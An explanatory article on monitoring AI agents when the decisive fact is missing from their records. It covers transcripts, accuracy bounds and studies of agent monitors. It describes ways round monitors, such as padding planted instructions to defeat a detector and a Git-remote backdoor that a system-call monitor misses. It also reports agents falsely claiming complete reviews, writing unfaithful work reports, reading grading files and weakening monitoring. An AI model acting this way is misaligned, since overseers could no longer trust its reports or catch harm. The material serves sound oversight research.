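# When the Safety-Relevant State Is Absent from What the Overseer Can Observe

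## What does it mean for a safety-relevant state to be unobserved?

Overseeing an AI system means judging whether its conduct is safe and stepping in when it is not. The overseer, which may be a person, an institution or another AI model, rarely watches events directly. It works instead from records, such as a log of the system's actions, the report the system writes at the end of a job, or a complaint that arrives a month later. Records leave things out, usually without harm. The safety-relevant state is unobserved when the records omit a fact that decides whether the conduct was safe, and would be exactly the same if that fact were different. The overseer then has to approve or object without knowing that fact.

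### Agents and their transcripts

The problem matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work through tools. The model writes a request, such as a shell command or a database query. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test such systems, uses "transcript" for the record of a run, which consists of the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls, and the results of those calls. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the agent's surroundings when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the only way to confirm that the reservation exists is to check the booking database.

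A transcript can record every exchange between a model and its tools and still miss most of what the tools did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) points out that a transcript's smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private login keys and uploads them, the transcript shows only the command that ran the script, not the files it read or the computer it sent them to. Agents typically run with the permissions of the user who started them, so one command can do a great deal that the transcript doesn't record.

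### States, channels and the function O

The state s is everything about the world and the system that bears on whether what happened is safe, whether or not it is observed. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes the files on a disk, the permissions stored inside a tool, other customers' data, and any later consequences. An observation channel is any source of records that depends on the state, such as a transcript, a network log, or customer complaints. Together, an overseer's channels form the observation function O, which maps each state s to records O(s). A monitor is any procedure that turns those records into a verdict such as "flag" or "approve".

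In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this construction to study human raters who see only part of what a model does. They write O: S → Ω, where S is the set of states and Ω the set of possible observations, and note that an observation can be ambiguous even without noise, because several states may produce it. In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software on a user's machine and the rater sees only the terminal log. The assistant can hide error messages by sending them to /dev/null, which discards them. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater cannot know whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

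Two states s and s′ are indistinguishable to the overseer when O(s) = O(s′). Such a pair matters for safety when s is safe and s′ is harmful. Most indistinguishable pairs differ only in things nobody cares about.

In practice the same state can produce slightly different records on different days, because a model rephrases its answers or a server responds more slowly. The definition then has to compare probabilities: two states are indistinguishable when every possible record is equally likely in both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) applies a test of this sort to agents. Two worlds count as equivalent if everything the agent may look up returns results with the same distribution in both. A lookup that returns only the first matching reservation, for example, gives back one reservation whether the customer has one or two. (The details of that reservation may still differ a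 little between the two worlds, and the size of such differences caps how much better than chance any monitor can do.)

The question is older than AI agents. Since the early 1960s, control theorists have studied when a system's outputs reveal its internal state. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) discusses distinct states that are "indistinguishable from an input-output point of view". Research on decisions under partial observation addresses the same difficulty for whoever has to act. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot in an office building where one corridor can look like another.

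That robot also shows why the definition should be applied to a sequence of observations rather than a single one. Kaelbling and colleagues put it in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third of being on each of the identical squares, and each move goes in the intended direction nine times out of ten. If it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is on the last square is 0.736. The sequence of moves and views makes that square much more likely than the other two, although all three look the same in any single view. So s is best read as a whole course of events and O(s) as everything the overseer receives along the way. Waiting and remembering help as long as something in that sequence depends on the fact in question.

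### A cleanup script that prints "finished"

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space and an employee tells an agent to free some. The agent finds a maintenance script that a former engineer left behind, runs it, and gets back one word, "finished". It reports that the cleanup is done. In world s, the script has deleted only old logs. In world s′, it has also deleted the only backup of the company's database. The backup was on a separate storage machine, so the server has the same amount of free space in both worlds. The transcripts are also identical, from the employee's instruction to the agent's closing message. Therefore, O(s) = O(s′).

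The loss of the backup is a side effect, a change beyond the action's reported result, and it does not appear anywhere in the report. If the script had printed the name of every file it removed, the two transcripts would have been different.

What the script deletes depends in turn on hidden tool state. Suppose the script reads a list of folders from a configuration file, and in the harmful world somebody added the backup folder to that list a year ago. The agent typed the same command in both worlds and had no reason to open the file. It knows no more about the change than its overseer does, so its closing message is honest in both cases, and questioning it about what it did would reveal nothing new. In the examples of Lang and colleagues, by contrast, the agent knows more than the rater and can exploit the difference.

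The harm can also be delayed. When a backup disappears, the database keeps running, and nobody notices the loss until a disk fails, perhaps months later, and somebody tries to restore the data. The failed restore is the first observation that distinguishes the world with a backup from the world without one, but by then the data can't be recovered.

Something close to this has happened with ordinary, non-AI software. In December 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise updated a script on Kyoto University's supercomputer. The script was meant to delete log files older than ten days, according to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University* (2022), but The Stack reported that it deleted almost all files older than that. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, were lost over some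 43 hours. Fourteen research groups lost data, and four of them could not restore it from backup. The university found the fault within two days and wrote to the affected users that evening. These were researchers' own files, but the loss of a backup that nobody opens could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Three ways to miss the harm

Suppose the backup is gone and the overseer has approved the run. The same approval could have three quite different explanations.

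The evidence may never have been recorded, as in the example so far. Or it may have been recorded but never read. For example, the script could have printed the names of all four thousand deleted files, with the backup listed somewhere after line three thousand, and the reviewer could have stopped after the first screen. Or the reviewer may have read the line naming the backup and not understood it, because its cryptic file name looked like one more old archive.

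It helps to write the verdict as a chain. The state s produces records O(s). The overseer takes in some part of them, P(O(s)). From that part it reaches a verdict by some rule g, so that

V(s) = g(P(O(s))).

If the overseer misses a line, the fault is in P, and if it misunderstands one, the fault is in g. More time, a second reviewer or a more capable model can fix either fault, because the records contain the difference between the two worlds. If O(s) = O(s′), however, that difference is lost before the overseer does anything. P receives the same input in both worlds, and so does g, so V(s) = V(s′) for any P and g.

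*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a one-line proof of the general case: if a judge cannot tell two inputs apart, anything it computes from what it perceives is the same for both. This covers a verdict, a monitor's flag and a judge's report about itself. The result holds however the computation works, so it applies equally to a panel of experts and to a model that reasons for a week. Adding judges helps only if one of them can distinguish a pair of inputs that all the others confuse. A second reviewer may well catch something the first one skipped in the four-thousand-line list, but cannot recover it if both see only the word "finished".

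The proof assumes that the judge's answer depends on the case only through what the judge perceives. A judge who flips a coin technically violates this assumption but gains nothing, since the coin has the same odds in both worlds. Background knowledge is more useful. An overseer who knows that old maintenance scripts often delete too much may flag every run of one, which would catch the lost backup but also flag the harmless run. This policy can be sensible when the possible loss is large, but it reflects a preference between errors and gives the overseer no information about which world is the actual one.

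Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested a very similar distinction on nine language models acting as monitors. Each model read a session in which a user asked for a piece of personal information and an assistant supplied either the user's own value or another customer's. In one condition, a fair coin flip decided which of two equally plausible values was the user's, so the text contained no evidence of whether a leak had occurred. In another, the leaked value was the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks flagged and the share of clean sessions approved. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

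When the blood group was visible, a twenty-line mechanical check scored 100% and the models averaged 58.9%. Their average rose to 83.8% when Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. The same hint did not help in the coin-flip condition, where the average went from 50.3% to 49.2%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A current model might spot a blood group in an address field without the hint, but it would still score 50% on the coin flips.

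A good overseer would go and look rather than judge by the word "finished", but this works by changing O. Once the overseer lists the contents of the storage machine, or reads the operating system's log of file deletions, it has a new channel, and s and s′ no longer produce the same records. Hermann and Krener similarly point out that states in a model of a physical system can be indistinguishable because the modeller has ignored something measurable, and that the solution is to add it to the model. The robot of Kaelbling and colleagues may also stop to read a sign on the wall, which is worth doing for the information alone.

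This also blurs the line between missing evidence and misunderstood evidence. Suppose the reviewer recognises the cryptic file name as a database backup. Deleting it is a disaster only if no other copy exists. If the company keeps an inventory of its backups, the reviewer is at fault for not checking it. If there is no inventory and no way to search for other copies, the file name is equally consistent with a harmless deletion and a disastrous one, and even an expert reviewer can only guess.

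How much an extra observation helps also depends on when the overseer makes it. Reading the configuration file before the script ran would have shown the overseer which of the two worlds it was in while the backup could still be saved. Listing the files on the storage machine the next morning would also have shown this, in time to make a new backup from the running database but not to recover the old one.

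## How accurate can a monitor be on the evidence it is given?

When the records are exactly the same in both worlds, a monitor can only guess. Often, though, they differ slightly. A script that deletes a large backup along with the old logs tends to free more space than one that deletes only the logs. A monitor can use that tendency, even though many harmless runs also free a lot of space. Xu uses a short piece of probability theory to calculate how much such evidence can help the best possible monitor, and then measures how much of it real language models use.

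### The bound and its proof

Let P0 be the distribution of records from safe runs and P1 the distribution from harmful runs. For any set A of possible records, P0(A) is the probability that a safe run produces a record in A, and P1(A) is the same probability for a harmful run. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P0(A) and P1(A) over all sets A. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when some set contains every record that safe runs produce and none that harmful runs produce.

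Now take any monitor, and let A be the set of records it approves. It approves a share P0(A) of the safe runs and flags a share 1 − P1(A) of the harmful ones. Its balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of the two:

BA = ½ [P0(A) + 1 − P1(A)] = ½ + ½ [P0(A) − P1(A)].

The last bracket is the difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 give to a single set, so it cannot be larger than TV. Therefore

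BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor chooses A, so the bound applies to any monitor, from a keyword filter to a superintelligence. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of deterministic monitors. Its score is an average of theirs, so it cannot be higher than the best score among them.

A monitor reaches the bound by approving exactly the records that are more probable in a safe run than in a harmful one. This rule is called a likelihood-ratio test. For any other set A of approved records, adding a record that safe runs produce more often increases P0(A) − P1(A), and so does removing one that harmful runs produce more often. When no such change is left to make, A is the set that the rule approves, and the difference equals TV. Xu points out that the inequality is a classical result for choosing between two equally likely hypotheses when both errors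 are equally bad. Using it as a standard for judging monitors is new.

Checking more often does not remove the limit. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which studies agents that work in long loops, proves that if an attack leaves the whole sequence of observations with the same distribution as in a clean episode, the chance of at least one alarm is the same with and without the attack. A monitor that checks every step and catches 90% of such attacks by the end of the episode would therefore also raise an alarm in 90% of clean episodes.

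In practice the overseer isn't given P0 and P1, and TV is usually unknown. Any monitor's measured balanced accuracy still gives a lower bound on TV, because the inequality can be rearranged to TV ≥ 2·BA − 1. For example, if a monitor scores 80%, TV is at least 0.6. At 50% the bound is zero, so the overseer can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the monitor is bad.

### The cleanup script with one more line in its log

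Suppose the cleanup script's log now contains an extra line whenever the script has freed more than 40 GB in total across all the machines it touched. The line appears in 20% of safe runs and 50% of harmful ones (the figures are invented). There are only two possible records, with and without the line, and the probability of each differs by 30 percentage points between safe and harmful runs. So TV is 0.3, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%.

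Flagging every run that has the line catches 50% of the harmful runs and approves 80% of the safe ones, for an average of 65%. Flagging every run, or none, averages 50%.

Balanced accuracy treats safe and harmful runs as if they were equally common. Suppose instead that one cleanup in 1,000 deletes the backup. In 100,000 runs the numbers would be:

| | Line appears (flag) | No line (approve) | Total |
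|---|---|---|---|
| Backup deleted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Only old logs deleted | 19,980 | 79,920 | 99,900 |

The monitor achieves the highest balanced accuracy possible on this log, but only 50 of its 20,030 flags (0.25%) are correct.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula, in a study of tools that predict whether defendants awaiting trial will commit violent crimes. Let π be the base rate of harm, and let LR be the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags divided by the share of safe cases that it flags. Then

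share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) · (1/LR)).

LR is 2.5 for the cleanup log. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, LR would have to be 999 for half the flags to be right, so a monitor that caught half the lost backups could flag only about one safe run in 2,000. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores doesn't help if the cases stay in the same order, because LR is then unchanged at every cut-off. Better-calibrated probabilities are useful for other reasons, but they won't make these flags more reliable.

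A flag that is right 0.25% of the time may still be worth having, depending on how much worse it is to lose a backup than to inspect a harmless run. If losing a backup is less than about 400 times as bad, the overseer should ignore the line and approve everything. If it is more than about 1,600 times as bad, the overseer should inspect every run, with or without the line. The line changes what the overseer should do only between those two figures.

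The same arithmetic affects real detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors of agents that have followed instructions an attacker planted in text the agents read. In the eleven published evaluations it audits, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors flagged 77% of attacked runs and 19% of the others. On a test set split about evenly, about 80% of its flags would be right, but that share falls to 7.6% when 2% of runs are attacked and to 0.4% when 0.1% are. A monitor built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much more capable model, flagged 87% of attacked runs but also 31% of the others, so at a 2% attack rate about 5% of its flags would be right.

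The rate of misconduct in deployment depends on what one counts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the coding sessions in a public dataset, and severe overselling of results in 1.8%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a monitor at OpenAI covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 trajectories, though this count excludes any misconduct the monitor missed.

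### Where a monitor loses accuracy

A real monitor usually scores below the bound. Xu calls the difference the oversight gap:

gap = (½ + ½ TV) − BA.

When TV is 0, no monitor can score above 50%, so a monitor that scores 50% has no gap. On the cleanup log, the same score leaves a gap of 15 points because the monitor doesn't use a line that would have improved its accuracy.

Xu then splits everything that separates a monitor from a perfect score into three parts. This requires a class H of monitors, which contains every rule that a monitor with a certain stock of background knowledge could apply. TV_H is the largest P0(A) − P1(A) that the rules in H can reach, and it is never more than TV. The parts are:

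- irreducible: ½ − ½ TV, which no monitor of these records can recover;
- knowledge: ½ (TV − TV_H), which a monitor could recover if it knew more about what the records mean;
- utilisation: ½ + ½ TV_H − BA, which the monitor could recover with what it already knows.

The irreducible, knowledge and utilisation losses add up to 1 − BA. Suppose the cleanup log lists the storage volumes that the script touched, and "vol7" appears exactly when the backup is gone. TV is then 1, so none of the loss is irreducible. A monitor that doesn't know what vol7 is loses 50 points through lack of knowledge. If it has the company's inventory open but never looks vol7 up, the same loss counts as poor utilisation.

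The line between knowledge and utilisation losses depends on H, so drawing it is partly a decision about what one can fairly expect of a monitor. The distinction is still useful because the two losses need different repairs. Abbasi and colleagues found something very like a knowledge loss. They trained a detector on the text of one set of agent runs, where it was nearly perfect, and then tested it on a second set. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of detector reached 0.996 when they trained it on other runs from the second set. The records therefore contained the evidence, but the first detector had learned the wrong signs.

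Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a similarly structured analysis of monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning can add at most √(2I) to the accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from the prompt alone, where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that property once the prompt is known. If I is zero, the reasoning adds nothing, but when I is positive the bound can be very loose. They attribute a practical monitor's shortfall from the ideal to two errors, misreading what the agent is about to do and misjudging whether it is bad. They expect the second error to dominate with current models, and a monitor that is more capable or has more time to compute can reduce it.

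### Nine models on a test with a known bound

Measuring the gap requires knowing TV, and Xu designed the leak test described earlier so that TV is known exactly. The test covers 40 fields, such as a delivery address, each with a pool of four values. In the coin-flip condition, the user's value and the other customer's come from the same pool, so the value in the transcript has the same distribution whether or not there was a leak, and TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu takes the leaked value from a different field's pool with probability λ. No value belongs to two pools, so anyone who knows the pools can recognise such a leak, and TV equals λ. The best possible score rises linearly from 50% at λ = 0 to 100% at λ = 1.

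At TV = 0, all nine models scored about 50%, the best possible accuracy. At TV = 1, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while the mechanical check scored 100%. The earlier figures of 58.9% and 83.8% cover only the seven models that were also tested with the hint about the right kind of value. The hint closed 61% of the gap between those models and the mechanical check, leaving 16 points that Xu doesn't explain.

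In a control condition, the leaked value was always one designated member of the field's own pool. TV is again 1, but the pattern comes from Xu's sampling procedure, so general knowledge of addresses or blood groups doesn't help the models find it. The models averaged 49.8%. Xu attributes that whole loss to missing knowledge, and the whole loss on the misplaced blood groups to utilisation.

Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to capability. The effect of one added sentence is good evidence for this. The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Xu found no significant correlation between a model's capability and its gap, but with nine models only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The set-up also made the task hard. The basic prompt told each model that it was a privacy monitor and asked whether the session was safe to release, without saying what a leak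 might look like. Answers were limited to 40 tokens (words or parts of words), which left almost no room to reason first. With more room, a model might have come up with the missing instruction by itself.

On cases with no evidence either way, some of the models mostly gave the same answer. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. Xu also gave the models the option of answering that they could not verify the session, which was correct in all of these cases, but they chose it 12.6% of the time.

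Counting only the leaks a monitor catches can make it look accurate even when it blocks nearly everything. Catch rates alone would also mislead in *trajectory-judge*, where Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a customer-support agent and paired each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Four types of fault, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A small model that read only the request and the reply caught between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the paired clean runs exactly as often, so its balanced accuracy on the pairs was 50%.

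The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. Its balanced accuracy on the pairs was about 84% when it saw every step but was asked only about the reply. In this test, the added evidence raised balanced accuracy by about 34 points, and the better instruction raised it by another 16. No instruction could have helped the model if it had seen only the reply.

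### How far the results carry over

Xu and Mohammadi both tested older models. On a different set of agent trajectories, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus model. Newer judges evidently extract much of the signal in trajectories, but the TV of that set is unknown, so the scores don't show how much signal the judges missed.

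Xu's sessions are also synthetic, and most are only two lines long. The score at TV = 0 stayed within a percentage point of 50% when the sessions were lengthened to as many as 64 turns. It also stayed there when the transcripts came from real server code with a known flaw that delivers one customer's cached data to another, although the leaked values still came from Xu's pools. These tests do not measure TV in ordinary deployments, where nobody designs the differences between harmful and harmless runs.

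In an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two frontier language models whether a single transcript could reveal a leak. Both judged all 40 fields undecidable, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias. The other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be meaningfully compared. Without bias, a split at least that lopsided would occur about three times in 100,000. TV was therefore above zero, and a crude rule that favoured small values could beat chance.

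Drawing the values at random and assigning them by coin flip removed the bias, and three of Xu's findings no longer held. One was that a model seemed stuck at 50% under every protocol; it reached 79% on the repaired test. The judges had reported that there was no evidence because they looked and found none. Even with a good judge, that is a poor way to establish that records are uninformative, so Xu argues that the absence of evidence must be proved from how the test was built.

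### Can a smarter overseer infer what it cannot see?

A natural objection is that intelligent observers often infer things they have not seen, as a good detective can solve a crime without a recording of it. An overseer far more capable than today's models might notice dozens of faint signs that a backup was gone and combine them in ways no one has thought of.

Combining weak hints can make an overseer much more accurate if the hints carry different information. Suppose the log contained ten hints, each as weak as the 40 GB line, appearing in 20% of safe runs and 50% of harmful ones, and independent of one another within each kind of run. An overseer that used a single hint could reach 65% accuracy. The best rule for all ten, flagging a run that shows at least four of them, is about 85% accurate. If all ten hints repeated the same fact about how much space the script freed, the limit would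 stay at 65%.

But the signs have to be in the records, and if they are, P0 and P1 already include them. A brilliant overseer can remove the knowledge and utilisation losses. The irreducible loss is the same for everyone who reads those records because, as Mahran showed, more thought cannot separate cases that look identical to the observer. Monitoring the agent's internal activations doesn't necessarily help either, because *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves the same chance limit for such a monitor as long as the decisive fact has not yet reached the agent.

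Xu tested a version of the objection by having the monitors imagine a second run of the same request, with another customer's data in the system, and compare its answer with the one in the transcript. Their balanced accuracy was 50.4%. The value they imagined matched the one a real second run would have produced 1.2% of the time, and most mismatches occurred because they repeated the value in the transcript. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the two answers, balanced accuracy averaged 90%, because the second run was new evidence.

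### Being wrong sometimes and being wrong half the time

Xu's bound is easy to confuse with an older impossibility result about properties such as "one customer's data never influences another customer's answer". Any single transcript could have come from a system that respects such a property or from one that violates it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a result of this kind for AI agents, showing that no monitor of single executions can enforce such a property both completely and without false alarms.

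That is a worst-case claim and involves no probabilities. It rules out a monitor that is never wrong, but doesn't determine how often a monitor must be wrong. The cleanup log also rules out a perfect monitor, since the 40 GB line can appear in either world. That would still be true if the line appeared in 1% of safe runs and 99% of harmful ones, yet the best monitor would then be 99% accurate. So the logical result doesn't imply that TV is 0, and Xu warns against treating the two as the same.

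A high TV also doesn't guarantee protection in the worst case. TV is calculated for a particular pair of distributions, and P1 describes only the harmful runs that somebody collected. An attacker, or an agent that wants to avoid notice, can produce different ones. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues that caught 77% of attacked runs relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can increase. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the detector caught only 3.3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agents.

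## What do agent transcripts leave out?

The accuracy limit depends on what the records contain, and for most agents the main record is the transcript. Because software writes the transcript automatically while the agent works, people can easily mistake it for a complete account of what happened.

### How a transcript is made

A harness is the program that connects a model to its tools. The model sends tool calls through it, each giving a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) explains that this format makes it possible to log the calls. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the agent program OpenClaw stores each call with an identifier, and stores the returned text under the same identifier with a time and an error flag.

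Bühler and colleagues describe an agent transcript as a series of triples, each containing a thought, an action and a result. Any of these three parts can be incomplete.

Some providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so the log has actions but no readable thoughts. Others seem to supply summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any recorded thinking, and the median thinking entry was 40 characters long.

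A single action in a transcript can set off a lot of activity that the transcript doesn't show. In one run, an agent used a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. The transcript records one action, but the code connected to Crossref 35 times. This omission is more serious when a script is malicious, like the one described earlier that uploads the user's login keys. Bühler and colleagues built a test case in which such a script is presented as a way to refresh a cache. After uploading the keys, it runs the check that the user expects, so the transcript shows one command that finishes without an error.

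The result contains only what the tool returns, so it omits any change the tool doesn't report, such as the deleted backup in the cleanup example. Readers often fill such gaps from general knowledge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that claimed npm, a package installer, had created a file. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates the file. That inference is sensible, but a user can configure npm not to create it, and the transcript could then look the same.

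Sometimes a whole triple is missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a service that creates a support ticket just before the agent's process crashes. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may show an unanswered request, or no request at all. When an agent hands work to other agents, their actions can end up in separate files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a log may record that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data.

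Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that developers had challenged and that the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them (14%), the records didn't establish what had happened in the work. The share could be higher among claims in general, since developers are less likely to challenge claims they can't check.

### Why the final report is weaker still

Many users read only the agent's final report. The report is part of the transcript, so any difference between safe and harmful runs that appears in the report also appears in the transcript. The total variation distance between safe and harmful runs therefore can't be higher for final reports than for whole transcripts, and it is usually lower.

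The reports also leave out most of what the agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of this is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A false claim is worse than an omission. One report stated that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files for text and never run them.

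Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent has departed from it. Their correlation of 0.55 overstates the evidence, because the way the measures are defined produces part of it. When the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested reports more directly. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full, and to report what they had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it, but agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In about 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27%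 it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

An overseer with the transcript could have caught all of these false claims, because Smyth and colleagues worked out from the transcripts which files each agent had seen. Yang and colleagues show that a model can do this kind of checking well. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions. In one case, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had been for an older version. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. However, they didn't score claims that the records couldn't settle, so these figures don't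 apply to facts missing from the transcript.

### Recording the agent from outside

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues built, adds a log of system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system when they start another program, open a file or connect to another computer. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and logs calls from the agent and every process it starts, including those started by a script. In the test case with the login keys, the log shows a data-transfer program opening the private key and then connecting to the outside server.

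AgentSpy's log also leaves out most operations on files that are already open, to keep the log's size manageable. An overseer can see that a program opened a file for writing, but not what it wrote.

AgentSpy supports two kinds of analysis. Conformance analysis measures whether the agent did what it should, such as following the developers' guidance. The result is a score for a person to interpret, because a task may have several acceptable approaches and the agent has until the run ends to meet its obligation. Safety analysis checks for actions the agent must never take, such as reading a private key. One system call is enough to prove a violation and trigger an alert.

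For the conformance analysis, AgentSpy counts the commands, files and hosts that each run used. It converts the counts of each type into proportions and compares two runs, a and b, by

similarity = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r)),

where pₐ(r) is resource r's share of its type in run a. The similarity is 1 if the runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they shared none. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts. It also calculates what share of the supplied guidance files the agent used.

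Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they always chose the other task whose guidance differed most.

The more interesting result concerns runs that looked fine. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test of the final result. Two of the researchers went through AgentSpy's reports on these and marked a combination if any of its three runs showed one of the following behaviours:

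| | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs passed | 40 | 27 | 21 | 88 |
| Activity unrelated to the task | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 (18%) |
| Of these, reading the grading files | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| Some or all guidance ignored | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 (17%) |

The most common unrelated activity was contacting an outside service that the task didn't call for. The totals don't show how much the models differed. The researchers marked unrelated activity in 41% of DeepSeek's combinations but only 5% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Ignoring the guidance was often harmless in itself, but it means a correct answer doesn't show that the agent followed the intended method. In two of DeepSeek's combinations, the agent ran the benchmark's own reference solution instead of working out the answer.

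These percentages measure what passing tests conceal, but some of that behaviour would have been plain to anyone who read the transcript. In the bibliography task, for example, the agent's unrequested web searches appear in the transcript as ordinary commands. Bühler and colleagues didn't count how many of the marked cases a transcript reader would have missed.

### An attack that crossed no line

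Their test of the safety analysis is more relevant to that question, because every attack was inside a script and the transcript would show only the command that ran the script. They took one attack from each of five categories: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service, installing malware and creating a backdoor. They ran each attack five times with an instruction to run the malicious script and five times without it, for 50 runs in all. They used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because such attacks often succeed against it.

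The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks. It raised no alert in the other 32 runs, so its balanced accuracy was about 89%. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but even if the 32 runs were fully independent, a true false-alarm rate of almost 9% would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty.

All four misses were backdoors. The script added a "remote" to the settings of Git, a program that records the history of a software project. A remote is a stored address to which a user can later send the code. The script made this change inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and it contacted no other computer. AgentSpy's general rules look for actions that cross a boundary, such as reading secrets, changing files outside the work folder or contacting an unapproved host. Adding the remote did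 none of these, and it would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address.

Bühler and colleagues suggest a rule that flags any new remote in a task with no reason to add one. Such a rule could work because AgentSpy can observe the change, so in Xu's terms these misses are a loss of knowledge and not an irreducible loss. But to apply the rule, the overseer needs to know what the task is for and, when the task does call for a new remote, who controls the address.

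AgentSight, an earlier system by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), tries to supply some of that missing context. It records both system calls and the messages between the agent and its model, then links them by process, timing and matching text such as file names. A second model checks whether the recorded actions fit the agent's stated goal. In one case study, an agent building a program followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task.

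This approach could catch a suspicious remote without a special rule, but the second model can make mistakes or be misled by text an attacker has planted. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% but reported only three case studies and no error rates, so we can't tell whether AgentSight is more accurate than AgentSpy.

### Finding the evidence in a long transcript

More complete records are also longer, and monitors already struggle to find what matters in ordinary transcripts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench to test this. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to identify the decision that most needed the user's attention, citing one or two pieces of evidence for it.

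Eight models, none among the strongest of late 2026, cited a correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For the three models that Sun and colleagues analysed by session length, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Grouping the same evidence by task usually raised scores, but the best was only 61%. The scoring is strict, because a monitor gets no credit for finding another questionable decision that the user didn't mention.

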